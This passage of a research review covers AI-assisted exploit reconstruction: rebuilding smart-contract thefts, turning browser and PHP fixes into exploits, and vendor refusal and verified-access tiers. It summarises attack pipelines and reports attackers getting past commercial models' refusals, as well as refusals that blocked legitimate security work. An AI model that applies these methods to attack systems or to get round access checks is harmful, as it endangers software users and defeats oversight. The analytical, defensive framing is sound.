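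That comparison assumes that all the models' training data ends before 2025. If some of it extends later, it may include accounts of some of the later attacks too, and the true effect of memory would be larger. The later incidents may also be easier or harder than the earlier ones.

In *EvoPoC*, Liang and colleagues report 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 16 of which the developers acknowledged or repaired. The model couldn't have memorised these flaws because they weren't yet public, so the system can do more than recall old attacks. The discoveries don't show how much recall contributed to its 85 reproductions.

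Park and Gleason's result also suggests that what a model remembers from training is of limited help. Volunteers had published a working program for each of the 20 attacks in the study, and GPT-5.4 may well have seen many of these programs in training. It still succeeded on only two attacks when it had no access to the real ones.

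## What does it give attackers that they did not already have?

Thieves could copy each other's attacks on smart contracts before language models could help them. On many blockchains, a new transaction waits in a public queue for a few seconds before it takes effect. Anyone watching the queue can spot a profitable transaction, send a copy that pays them instead, and offer a higher fee so that the copy goes first. Traders call this front-running, and it is known as attack imitation when the copied transaction is a theft.

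The simplest copying programs, or bots, replace the sender's address with their own and check whether the result makes money. In 2021 a bot with no means of recognising an attack accidentally foiled the theft from Punk Protocol by copying the thief's transaction and running its copy first. The money later went back to the project. In December 2022 someone front-ran an attack on the AES project for their own gain, the first well-known case of its kind.

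### Copying without a language model

Attackers responded by writing contracts that only they could use, which defeated simple copying. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) presented APE, a system that could often copy such attacks anyway. APE runs the pending transaction on a private copy of the chain, works out who receives the money, and makes its own version of any contract that would prevent copying. It uses conventional program analysis and takes 0.07 seconds on average. At the time, Ethereum added a new block, a batch of transactions that take effect together, about every 13 seconds.

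In a test on past transactions from August 2021 to July 2022, APE could have earned $148.96 million on Ethereum and $42.70 million on BNB Smart Chain, a rival blockchain. APE copies any profitable transaction, including ordinary trades, so most of this money wouldn't have come from thefts. The 35 known attacks it could have copied account for $73.74 million, or about 38% of the combined total.

*Your Exploit is Mine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents STING, a system for defenders that copies an attack to take the money first and return it to the victim. In tests on 62 past Ethereum attacks, STING could have intercepted 54, while ordinary copying bots could have intercepted 12. The main version took a median of 0.29 seconds to run. Of the eight attacks it missed, five needed transactions in more than one block, and three required cryptographic proofs tied to the attacker's own address.

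STING depends on seeing the attack in the public queue, and by 2024 that had become rare. *BACKRUNNER* (Shou, Ke and colleagues, 2024) examined 158 transactions from 54 attacks and found that only 17 had been publicly visible beforehand. Attackers had sent most of the others through private channels. Copying bots saved less than $31.5 million, or 8.7% of the losses.

Even when an attack is visible, competition to copy it can use up most of the money. Shou and colleagues set up a contract holding $3,000 as bait and attacked it themselves in public. At least six bots tried to copy the attack, placing 189 bids in under 600 milliseconds. Fees took about 80% of the money, and less than $500 was left to rescue.

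The researchers' own system, BackRunner, copies attacks at two other moments. Before a theft, it tries to use the attacker's contract first, which is possible because most attackers put their contract on the chain shortly before they use it. After a theft, it adapts the attack to similar contracts and moves the money out of them before a thief can. The researchers ran BackRunner on live blockchains in December 2023 and May 2024 and rescued $11.2 million in 28 incidents.

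About $4 million of that was automatic. The other $7.2 million came from two incidents in which the researchers had to adjust the program by hand.

None of these three systems explains an attack. APE doesn't need information about the original transaction's purpose, and Qin and colleagues state that it can't create new attacks. STING doesn't analyse the victim's contract. BackRunner tries different numbers until an adapted attack makes a profit, which can work even if no one knows why the attack succeeds.

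Sometimes the search for numbers fails. The theft from KyberSwap, an exchange, relied on four exact numbers that triggered a rounding error, and BackRunner couldn't find another four that worked elsewhere. Shou and colleagues suggest that guidance from a person or a language model would help in such cases. TxRay's results only partly support this, since about half of its programs still contained values the attacker had chosen.

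### How TxRay compares

Wang and colleagues tested whether TxRay's programs could also be used to imitate attacks, using 32 Ethereum attacks from the year that APE's developers had studied. TxRay produced a working program for all 32. By the researchers' count, STING covered 27 of the 32, and APE covered 10 of the 29 for which its results were available.

Wang and colleagues report that TxRay's coverage was 15.6 percentage points higher than STING's and 65.5 points higher than APE's. TxRay covered about 19% more attacks than STING and nearly three times as many as APE.

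TxRay's lead over STING depends on five attacks, and STING clearly failed on only three of them: Poly Network, Beanstalk and Audius. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had excluded the fourth, the $624 million theft from Ronin Network, because they attributed it to stolen keys or insiders. Key thefts also fall outside TxRay's "anyone-can-take" definition, and Wang and colleagues left out a theft from Harmony for that reason. The fifth attack, on Akutar, doesn't appear in STING's published results.

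Wang and colleagues also make errors in STING's favour, crediting it with covering the attacks on Qubit Finance and Build Finance, which STING's developers had excluded from their test. Wang's team had to rely on published results because neither rival system's code was public.

Memory may also have helped TxRay. The attacks took place in 2021 and 2022, well before GPT-5.1's training data ends, and all 32 came from the volunteer archive DeFiHackLabs. Wang and colleagues read the model's reasoning and concluded that it had worked from the blockchain evidence, but they advise treating the result with caution.

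The biggest difference is time. APE and STING have to finish before the next block, whereas TxRay worked on attacks that were years old.

| System | Language model | Attacks copied or rebuilt | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE | No | 35 in simulation | 0.07 seconds on average |
| STING | No | 54 of 62 in simulation | 0.29 seconds (median) |
| BackRunner | No | 28 incidents on live blockchains | Often under 0.3 seconds, longer if it has to search for numbers |
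| TxRay | Yes | 32 of 32 in simulation | 59 minutes (median in the live trial) |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TxRay is far too slow to race a pending attack. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and TxRay typically takes almost 300 blocks to go from the first alert to a finished program. Its fastest case in the live trial took half an hour. TracExp averages about four minutes, which is still around 20 blocks.

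The test therefore shows that TxRay can rebuild more kinds of attack after they happen, but not that it could intercept them. Even a much faster version could not detect most attacks in advance, because attackers hide them. The older systems are better for stealing from another thief or rescuing money from one.

### What is left to steal?

The thief has usually taken the money by the time anyone rebuilds the attack. The rebuilt exploit works on a forked chain because that copy of the blockchain restores the victim's balance, but on the live blockchain the contract may be empty. If no other contract has the same flaw, the exploit is of little use to another thief.

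The first contract attacked is often not the only vulnerable one. In December 2023 the first attack on a project called INS20 took $2,000, and later attacks took more than $692,000. The first attack on Curve Finance cost $11 million, and later ones on similar contracts cost more than $60 million. After the first Grok attack, hundreds of other contracts remained vulnerable. The Balancer theft also spread to projects that had copied Balancer's code.

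Shou and colleagues estimated that, in the 54 attacks they studied, a perfect version of BackRunner could have rescued more than $115 million by acting before the first theft and more than $246 million by acting afterwards. That suggests about two-thirds of the money at risk was still there after the first theft.

The estimate counts every transaction after the first, including those by the same thief, so it doesn't show that a second thief would have had time to rebuild the attack. A large part of it probably comes from Euler Finance, where BackRunner could have saved more than $160 million in simulation by going through the lender's pools. The original attacker emptied several of those pools, so an outsider who needed an hour to write a program might have found little left.

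Copies of the same code on other blockchains can stay exposed for longer. In 2023 thieves took $2.1 million from Onyx Protocol on Ethereum and $600,000 from Midas Capital on BNB Smart Chain through the same flaw, which both projects had inherited from an older lender, Compound. *Learning from the Past* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses these two cases to introduce a system that looks for such repeats.

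### Moving an exploit to another contract

Sun and colleagues' system, PoCShift, starts from existing proofs of concept. The researchers kept 201 that ran and could be adapted, covering attacks from 2018 to July 2024. PoCShift runs each one and extracts the essential steps, the conditions the attack requires, and a check on whether it succeeded. It then looks for other contracts with a nearly identical vulnerable function, adapts the proof of concept to each match, and tests it in a simulation.

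The researchers applied the technique to 979,512 contracts with published source code on seven blockchains and produced working exploits for 256 of them. In 64 cases, the exploit came from an attack on a different blockchain. Only 23 of the 256 contracts belonged to the same project as the original victim, so a warning to that project's users would have missed most of the others.

PoCShift, as its paper describes it, doesn't use a language model. It reads code with an ordinary parser and finds similar functions by comparing digital fingerprints. Two specialists wrote the rules that turn recorded events, such as a token transfer, into conditions for the attack. Like BackRunner, it shows that conventional software could already carry an attack from one victim to another.

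The 256 contracts are about one in 3,800 of those tested. PoCShift tests whether an exploit works, not how much money it could take, and some of the contracts may have been almost empty. Blockchain platforms had already flagged 13 of them as exploited or as phishing scams. On the other hand, the search covered only contracts with published source code and flaws for which somebody had already written a program.

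A language model could make the biggest difference at that last point. PoCShift can't start until a proof of concept exists, and Sun and colleagues note a delay between an attack and the publication of one. TracExp and TxRay could shorten that wait for both thieves and defenders, including for attacks that volunteers never reproduce.

A correct explanation may also help someone recognise the same mistake in code that looks different. BackRunner and PoCShift look for contracts that resemble the victim's, so they can miss contracts where the same mistake is written differently. TxRay describes the mistake itself. Being able to recognise it in different code is probably the most important new capability that a rebuilt attack offers, but none of these studies measured how many more vulnerable contracts this would reveal.

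### Finding attacks without a record

A thief with a capable model may not need to wait for someone else's attack to copy. In a study that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues (not the team that built ReX) tested ten models on 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models had the contracts' source code but not the recorded attacks, and each had up to eight attempts. Together they exploited 207 of the contracts, or 51%.

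The researchers looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, to reduce the chance that the models were recalling known attacks. Three models together exploited 19 of these contracts, or about 56%, for a maximum of $4.6 million in simulated proceeds. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the money. The study also reports that proceeds on recent contracts doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, but this is a shaky measure of how fast the models improved because so much of the money came from two contracts.

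The researchers then looked for flaws that nobody had reported. They chose 2,849 recent contracts on BNB Smart Chain that had published source code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each went through all of them once, in simulation, and both found two new flaws. In one contract, a function meant only to estimate a user's rewards credited the user with extra tokens. The other contract let anyone collect fees if a token's creator hadn't named a recipient.

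| GPT-5's search of 2,849 contracts | |
|---|---|
| Simulated proceeds | $3,694 |
| Cost of running the model | $3,476 |
| Difference | $218 |
| Cost per contract searched | $1.22 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |

A profit of $218 is close to breaking even, and it doesn't account for the researchers' time or for rivals who might have taken the money first. The profit also depended heavily on the date. The first flaw was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it but could have yielded nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract's token had more money behind it.

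Xiao, Killian and colleagues consider their costs an upper bound because they did little to narrow down the contracts before the search. They also found that the amount of text Claude models had to process per successful exploit fell by about two-thirds in just under six months. Stronger models have appeared since, and the later results of *EvoPoC* and *CyberChainBench* suggest the same trend.

Finding a flaw from a recorded attack is still far cheaper than finding a new one. TxRay's median costs add up to about $4.40 per attack, compared with $1,738 for each new flaw in Anthropic's study. But a new flaw is more useful to a thief, because nobody may be guarding against it yet. A recorded flaw is public, and the thief still has to find another contract that has it and holds money. As models get better at finding new flaws on their own, recorded attacks should become less useful to thieves.

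### Are thieves already using models?

Security firms say that criminals use language models to search old contracts for flaws. Their evidence is mostly circumstantial, as with the theft of about $26 million from Truebit in January 2026. The vulnerable contract dated from 2021 and used an old version of the Solidity language that lacked a now-standard protection against arithmetic errors.

Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn called the theft a likely candidate for AI involvement, according to DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*. Urrutia reasoned that models make old code easier to check, so contracts like Truebit's become more attractive targets. Nobody has confirmed that the thief used a model. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* reports that Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency,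 found that the thief had carried out a smaller attack days earlier, which suggests a systematic search.

A systematic search doesn't require a language model, though. PoCShift searched almost a million contracts without one. Staff at Hacken, another security firm, told DL News that they had seen identical attacks on many contracts at once and thousands of contracts probed within minutes. Hacken's Stephen Ajayi described the pattern as consistent with "scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance", but it doesn't show that attackers used language models, because ordinary scripts have been able to do this for years.

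Chainalysis also counted at least $36.7 million in thefts over six months from projects whose contracts had no published source code. According to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*, the firm links the increase to AI, because models can now analyse decompiled code faster than any human team can. This is plausible, but the Truebit theft alone accounts for about 70% of the total, so whether the figure reflects AI use depends largely on how that one theft was carried out.

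CertiK is more cautious. It counted 344 incidents and more than $1.3 billion in losses in the first half of 2026, according to an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange LCX. Natalie Newson, an investigator at CertiK, said it can be difficult to prove whether a thief used AI to find an exploit, so she looks for changes in behaviour instead. She has seen a large increase in attacks on older contracts and those without published code.

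A series of large thefts in April 2026 also led to speculation that AI was involved. Cointelegraph reported that nobody had conclusively linked any of them to flaws found by AI, and that the biggest had targeted infrastructure or governance, not smart contracts. Some observers wondered whether the thieves had used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from wide release because of its hacking abilities. The Next Web found no evidence that they had access to it.

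Some databases record AI involvement on even weaker grounds. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes a $4.7 million theft to attackers using AI tools. The reason it gives is that a news article mentioned AI's growing ability to analyse and exploit old code, but this general remark doesn't show that these attackers used AI. Counts of AI-assisted thefts based on such entries will probably be too high.

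Better evidence may be hard to find because the ledger keeps an attacker's compiled contract, which usually doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it. Given what the models can do and how little they cost, it would be surprising if no thief had used one. But these reports don't support an estimate of how often thieves use models or how much money is involved. The reports also concern searches for flaws in existing code, and none describes a thief who used a model to rebuild a recorded attack.

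### What defenders gain

Defenders have a clearer record of success, at least with the older systems. BlockSec's copying bot has rescued more than $15 million since 2022, according to Shou and colleagues. The researchers returned everything BackRunner recovered, including $620,000 that it saved automatically for more than 8,100 victims. They tried to contact a project's developers before acting, and went ahead only with permission or after two hours without a reply. One of them also checked every adapted attack by hand before BackRunner sent it.

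An explanation of how an attack worked is probably more useful to defenders than to thieves. A thief copying an attack only needs the code to make money, but a developer has to know what went wrong to fix it. TxRay also provides a dataset of 196 incidents from nine blockchains, each with working exploit code, which other researchers can use to test tools that detect attacks.

Models can also help before a contract goes live. *PoCo* turned auditors' findings into three times as many logically correct exploit programs as simpler ways of using the same models did. Auditors can use these programs to show developers that a flaw is real. PoCShift can similarly demonstrate flaws that have already led to a theft. In a test on 5,713 contracts, it exploited 62 of the 67 known to be vulnerable, with no false alarms. It took 3.8 hours, while two older tools took 133 and 210 hours and found far less.

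The costs in Anthropic's study favour developers who check their own code. A thief would have had to pay for 2,849 searches to find two flaws, whereas a developer with one contract would pay about $1.22 for a similar search. One search can miss a flaw, but a developer could run hundreds for less than the thief would spend per flaw found. Xiao, Killian and colleagues released their benchmark partly for this reason, arguing that attackers already have a strong incentive to build such tools themselves.

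The advantage is smaller for contracts already in use, because developers generally can't change a contract's code after release and many have stopped maintaining their old ones. Urrutia points out that thieves can profit from contracts too small to justify a similar effort by defenders. He also argues that a single audit before release is no longer enough, so projects would have to keep checking old code with the latest models. Early signs suggest this can work. In early 2026, Octane Security used its AI tool to find a serious flaw in Nethermind, one of the programs that run the Ethereum network.

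Someone also has to be available to act on a warning. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used agents that found new flaws in two contracts, but they couldn't reach the developers of either. In the first case, they were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a security group, when an anonymous volunteer recovered all the money and returned it to its owners. In the second, a thief who had found the flaw independently took about $1,000 four days after the agents discovered it.

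## How much time do defenders have once a fix or a warning is public?

Developers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software after release, which is generally not possible with a smart contract. But they have to publish the fix before users can install it, and attackers can study it in the time between, called the patch gap.

The blockchain findings apply only partly to ordinary software. An attacker who wants to reuse a flaw in ordinary software usually starts from a fix, an advisory (a notice that describes the flaw) or a rumour, rather than the record of a complete attack. But testing is often just as easy, because anyone can install an old version of a browser on their own computer and attack it repeatedly, much as investigators do on a forked chain.

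### Six Firefox releases

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public. Its programmers add security fixes to the source code before users receive them, and they describe the fixes as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which describes a test of whether a freely available model could take advantage of the patch gap. The model was GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. The goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. A real attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website.

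For each Firefox release, the researchers gave the model that version of the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the release date. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached the stable version and let it run unaided for up to 48 hours. The model had to identify which changes fixed security flaws, choose which flaws to exploit and build the attack.

GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six browser versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. TxRay needs about an hour and $4.40 for a typical blockchain theft. The missing record explains only part of that difference, because a browser is a much harder target than most smart contracts.

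Six releases in about 40 days is roughly one a week. An attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would have had four or five days left before the next version came out, and longer against anyone slow to update.

The fixes alone weren't enough, though. In one attempt, the model used a fix for a memory bug to work out how to read and change memory inside the browser, but it had to add several more stages to get past Firefox's other protections and reach the file. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and they expect the repair to make future attacks of this kind harder. They describe only one unpublished flaw, so several of the successes probably shared a crucial component, which would make six out of six weaker evidence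 than it looks.

The $1,000 figure also leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker targeting the current version could avoid some of that expense because they wouldn't need to hide later information from the model. But a newcomer would probably need some trial and error before getting the cost of an attack down to $1,000.

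The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a more capable open-weight model might do better.

Other assessments also found GLM 5.3 capable of such work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete exploits on its own. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but a US government testing centre had also rated the model highly less than two weeks earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM 5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months before, so the Firefox result is not the limit of what AI can do with a published fix.

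### Hundreds of published flaws

Most published flaws are in software that is less well defended than a browser. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Genie*, tested how many of them a group of agents could reproduce. Their system starts from an entry in the CVE catalogue and works in four stages:

1. It collects the source code of the vulnerable version, along with the fix and any advisories, and summarises what matters for an attack.
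2. It installs the vulnerable software in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software.
3. It writes an exploit.
4. It writes a second program, which checks whether the exploit triggered the flaw.

In each stage that writes or installs something, one agent does the work and another criticises it.

CVE-Genie reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025. They came from 267 projects written in 22 programming languages. The average cost was $2.77 per vulnerability. If that average includes the failures, each successful reproduction cost about $5.44.

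Ullah and colleagues compare this with an earlier project in which 43 specialists spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or almost ten hours per flaw. The flaws were different, so we can't tell exactly how much labour the agents save, but it must be a great deal. Setting up the old software takes much of the time in such projects. Blockchain investigators avoid that work by using a forked chain.

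The 51% matches TracExp's success rate on blockchain attacks, but this doesn't mean that a catalogue entry is as useful as an execution trace. Some advisories, including the one Ullah and colleagues use to explain their system, give the agents a published proof-of-concept exploit to work from. The success rate could well be lower for flaws with only a published fix. CVE-Genie's agents also write their own success checks, which risks false passes like those Gezgin and colleagues found in *PoC-Gym*.

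However, the agents had to do more than an attacker, who doesn't need a reusable check and may already have a copy of the vulnerable software running. OpenAI's o3, working without the surrounding system, didn't complete the whole task for any vulnerability. That probably reflects the number of stages as much as the model's ability to write exploits.

### A crash, an exploit and an intrusion

Reports on AI and hacking often use "exploited" for results that differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

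| Result | What it demonstrates | What an attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Some input reaches the flaw and makes the program fail | Control over what the program does next |
| Working exploit | The attacker can make the program do something useful, such as hand over a file | A real target that runs the vulnerable version and that the attacker can reach |
| Successful intrusion | The attack worked on somebody's system despite its other defences | Time to reach the data or machines they want |

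A crash alone can do harm by taking a service offline. But many crashes never lead to anything worse, because modern systems have protections that make memory errors hard to control.

The security vendor Anyday Security reports in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) that it gave GLM 5.3 the advisory and the fix for each of several hundred flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. It says the model "exploited" more than 200 of them, at a median cost of $25.42. But it counts a flaw as exploited if the model reached "at least a reproducible crash", so the total can combine crashes with working exploits. The company doesn't say how many got further than a crash, or exactly how many flaws it tried. It also offers the resulting exploits to defenders through its own service, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

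One of its examples, involving a flaw in Linux's networking code, went further. The model first produced a memory error, which a sanitizer confirmed. The company's system then developed this, for $48.65, into an exploit that gives an ordinary user full privileges on the machine. The exploit works locally, so an attacker would first need some way to run programs on the victim's computer.

The Firefox attacks were working exploits because the web page obtained the file, but the researchers attacked only their own copies of the browser. A criminal would also have to get people to visit the page before Mozilla's update reached them, and avoid detection long enough to use the stolen passwords.

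### Attackers who start from a fix

Criminals have built a tool that does much the same as Epoch AI's experiment. On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an operation that Google's analysts believe was the first cyberattack run by AI from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the tool, which the analysts call "exploit_agent". Its agents continuously compare the code of widely used programs before and after a fix, infer what was wrong, draft an exploit and run it. They use both leading commercial models and models that run on the attackers' own machines.

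Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as the targets. The analysts concluded from Russian comments in the code that the attackers speak Russian, but they didn't name a group or a country. "Fully automated" refers to the intrusions, as someone still had to set up the tool. One file contained instructions on where to enter the keys for the AI services.

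Google's finding is the best evidence that attackers already use models to turn fixes into exploits. It doesn't show how much time defenders have, because Otto doesn't report how long after a fix the tool produced its first working exploit. He also doesn't say what share of its exploits worked.

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Fixes came out on 21 October, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws began four days earlier, on 17 October. Mass activity followed shortly after the fixes. At least one attacker knew about the flaws without needing the fixes, and many others seem to have waited for them. Defenders therefore had no time to patch before the first attempts and very little before the mass activity.

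Otto reports that hundreds of supposed PHP exploits appeared online within days of the fix, but most didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. The security firm VulnCheck had already noticed this pattern. Its researcher Peterson (2026) writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written proofs of concept now commonly follow the announcement of a prominent flaw. When his team rejects an online repository, the most common reason is that it contains no exploit code, only a write-up or a placeholder.

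A few working exploits are enough to cause serious harm. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how a suspected China-linked attacker used an AI-assisted exploit to take full control of 25 servers. The attacker also targeted the system that manages user accounts on a US government-affiliated network. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the theft of password data from a European government body, with signs that the attackers had used AI agents. These were real intrusions, but the descriptions leave open how much the models contributed, and skilled attackers have for many years broken into networks soon after a fix was released.

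### Copying an attack from a report or from traffic

There seems to be no well-documented case of an attacker using a model to rebuild someone else's attack from a threat report or recorded network traffic, which would be the closest equivalent to what TracExp and TxRay do.

SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a case fairly close to turning an observed attack into an exploit. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse vulnerabilities and check proofs of concept. Google's analysts believe the group built up a collection of exploits too large to manage without AI. However, nothing in the account suggests that APT45 reconstructed a particular intrusion.

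Also in May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned a mass attack with an exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. This was a different kind of attack because the exploit used a zero-day, a flaw that the software's developer doesn't yet know about. The criminals therefore had no fix to read, and there is no sign that they were copying an earlier attack.

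Attackers may have better material to work from than threat reports, which usually leave out details needed to write a working exploit. Captured traffic can contain the exploit itself, but few outsiders see the traffic from an intrusion. Attackers may also be copying observed attacks without anyone noticing, because a finished exploit seldom reveals what its writer started from.

### When a rumour is enough

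Anil Madhavapeddy is a computer scientist at Cambridge and one of the main developers of the compiler for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he reported that within about ten minutes of OCaml developers sharing a security patch for discussion, a website was receiving requests that probed for a way to reach files it shouldn't serve. Preparing such a patch normally takes a few days, and he considers a release within a week or two reasonable. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that automated systems are monitoring public code.

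Madhavapeddy then tried something similar with his own agents. According to the passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), they found the exploit when he had only a rough idea of the flaw, so he could have used it well before the public fix was available.

Attacks on Balancer began five days after its vague warning in 2023. Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that such a warning may now reveal a flaw much faster. But this is one developer's account, and ten minutes is the time to the first probes, not to a successful attack. Automated scanners also constantly send this kind of request to websites, so some of the probes may have been unrelated to the patch. And Madhavapeddy, as a main developer of a language, knows better than most people where to tell an agent to look, even with only a rough idea of the flaw.

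The second part of the account is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on what the people behind the probes knew. If an agent can find a flaw knowing only its general subject, the published fix gives an attacker little extra help, and the danger begins as soon as that subject becomes known. Open-source projects usually handle serious flaws under an embargo, in which a small group prepares the fix before anyone announces it. Willison says that finding flaws this quickly appears incompatible with existing embargo practices.

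### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

Few published vulnerabilities lead to attacks like these. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, and that share has held steady as the number published has grown. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted slightly fewer for 2026 and 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI.

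A similar figure had come out in the summer. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites a VulnCheck researcher who said that, for now, AI helps people find vulnerabilities more than it helps them exploit them.

If CVE-Genie can reproduce half of a large sample of flaws for a few dollars each, the cost of writing an exploit can't be the main reason that attackers ignore nearly 99% of flaws. Attackers also need a target worth the trouble, and many newly published flaws are probably minor or in programs that few organisations use. They can also use stolen passwords and deceptive emails instead.

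But if the exploited share stays constant while the total grows, the number of exploited vulnerabilities grows too. Taking 1.4% of each year's count gives roughly 670 exploited vulnerabilities for 2025 and 1,400 for 2026, which still has several weeks left. A security team that has to fix every vulnerability attackers use would have about twice as much work. The 2026 figure may also rise, since attackers sometimes start exploiting a flaw long after its publication, and nobody can count undetected exploitation.

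Google's figures show a similar trend. Otto reports that Google's analysts counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. This doesn't contradict VulnCheck, because the number of exploited flaws can rise quickly while the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same. However, the August count covers only one month, and a shorter patch gap wouldn't have helped against zero-days.

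The 1.4% figure also doesn't measure how soon attackers will use a particular flaw, which is what a defender wants to know. The average over 100,000 mostly obscure flaws is a poor guide to a flaw in Firefox or PHP.

Many security teams have decided what to fix first by checking whether a public proof of concept exists, but this now works less well. Most of the supposed PHP exploits were useless, so a public exploit can be a false alarm. Conversely, Anyday Security found no public exploit for 80% of the flaws for which GLM 5.3 built a working one. If Anyday Security is right, a team that waits for a public exploit before fixing a flaw may leave it open to attackers who can build their own.

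### Shortening the gap

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, then move them quickly from test versions to the public version. They also advise against fixing several flaws in one release if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but a week is still longer than the 12 to 48 hours that GLM 5.3 needed.

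Projects whose volunteers work in the open have difficulty keeping fixes private, and the OCaml case suggests that even a discussion among developers can reveal too much. Companies that don't publish their source code have more control over timing, but a fix becomes visible in the compiled program as soon as it ships. Anthropic has shown on Windows that its Mythos model can work from compiled fixes. Ament and colleagues haven't tested open-weight models on this, but they expect the threat to grow.

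Faster releases also help only the people who install them. A browser can update itself overnight, but a company may have to test a new version of its server software before switching to it. According to Arghire, many of the servers that PHP2Shell threatened were running outdated versions of PHP. The patch gap for such machines can last for years.

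## What limits misuse, and how well do the limits hold?

Faster updates limit the damage from an exploit that somebody has already written. AI developers and researchers can also try to keep attackers from getting one in the first place.

A model that refused every request for exploit code would also turn away defenders, who routinely ask for it to test an explanation of an attack or to check a fix. An attacker who wants to copy the attack could ask for the same program in the same words.

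Defenders also need exploits to tell correct reports from incorrect ones. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) notes that Code4rena, which runs competitions to find flaws in smart contracts, discourages reports generated by language models because so many are wrong. A working exploit is the best evidence that a report is right, so a model that never writes one is of limited use to the people who check these reports.

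Refusals have blocked legitimate work and have not reliably stopped attackers. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had begun to block exploit development that it had allowed days earlier. The attackers whose tool Google described in November were using leading commercial models, so some attackers do get through. It isn't possible to count how many others gave up.

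### Checking who is asking

OpenAI and Anthropic now relax their refusals for users who verify their identity. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and compares how the models respond to the same request for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in widely used web software. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused or offered something safer, such as a tool that looks for vulnerable versions. For a user with Trusted Access, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

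A second request was to run the exploit against a live system. GPT-5.5 declined, even for the user with Trusted Access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to a small group of defenders, built the attack and tried it on a local test server.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking. In May, then, most of the ability was already in a model that anyone could use, and only refusals and monitoring limited its misuse. An attacker who got past them would have gained nearly as much as one who obtained the restricted model.

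OpenAI writes that wider access will require more confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. An identity check confirms only who the user is. A verified employee of a security firm can still attack a system without its owner's consent, so OpenAI also has to monitor what approved users do.

In August, OpenAI divided its security project, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers and added a new restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

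Anthropic had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
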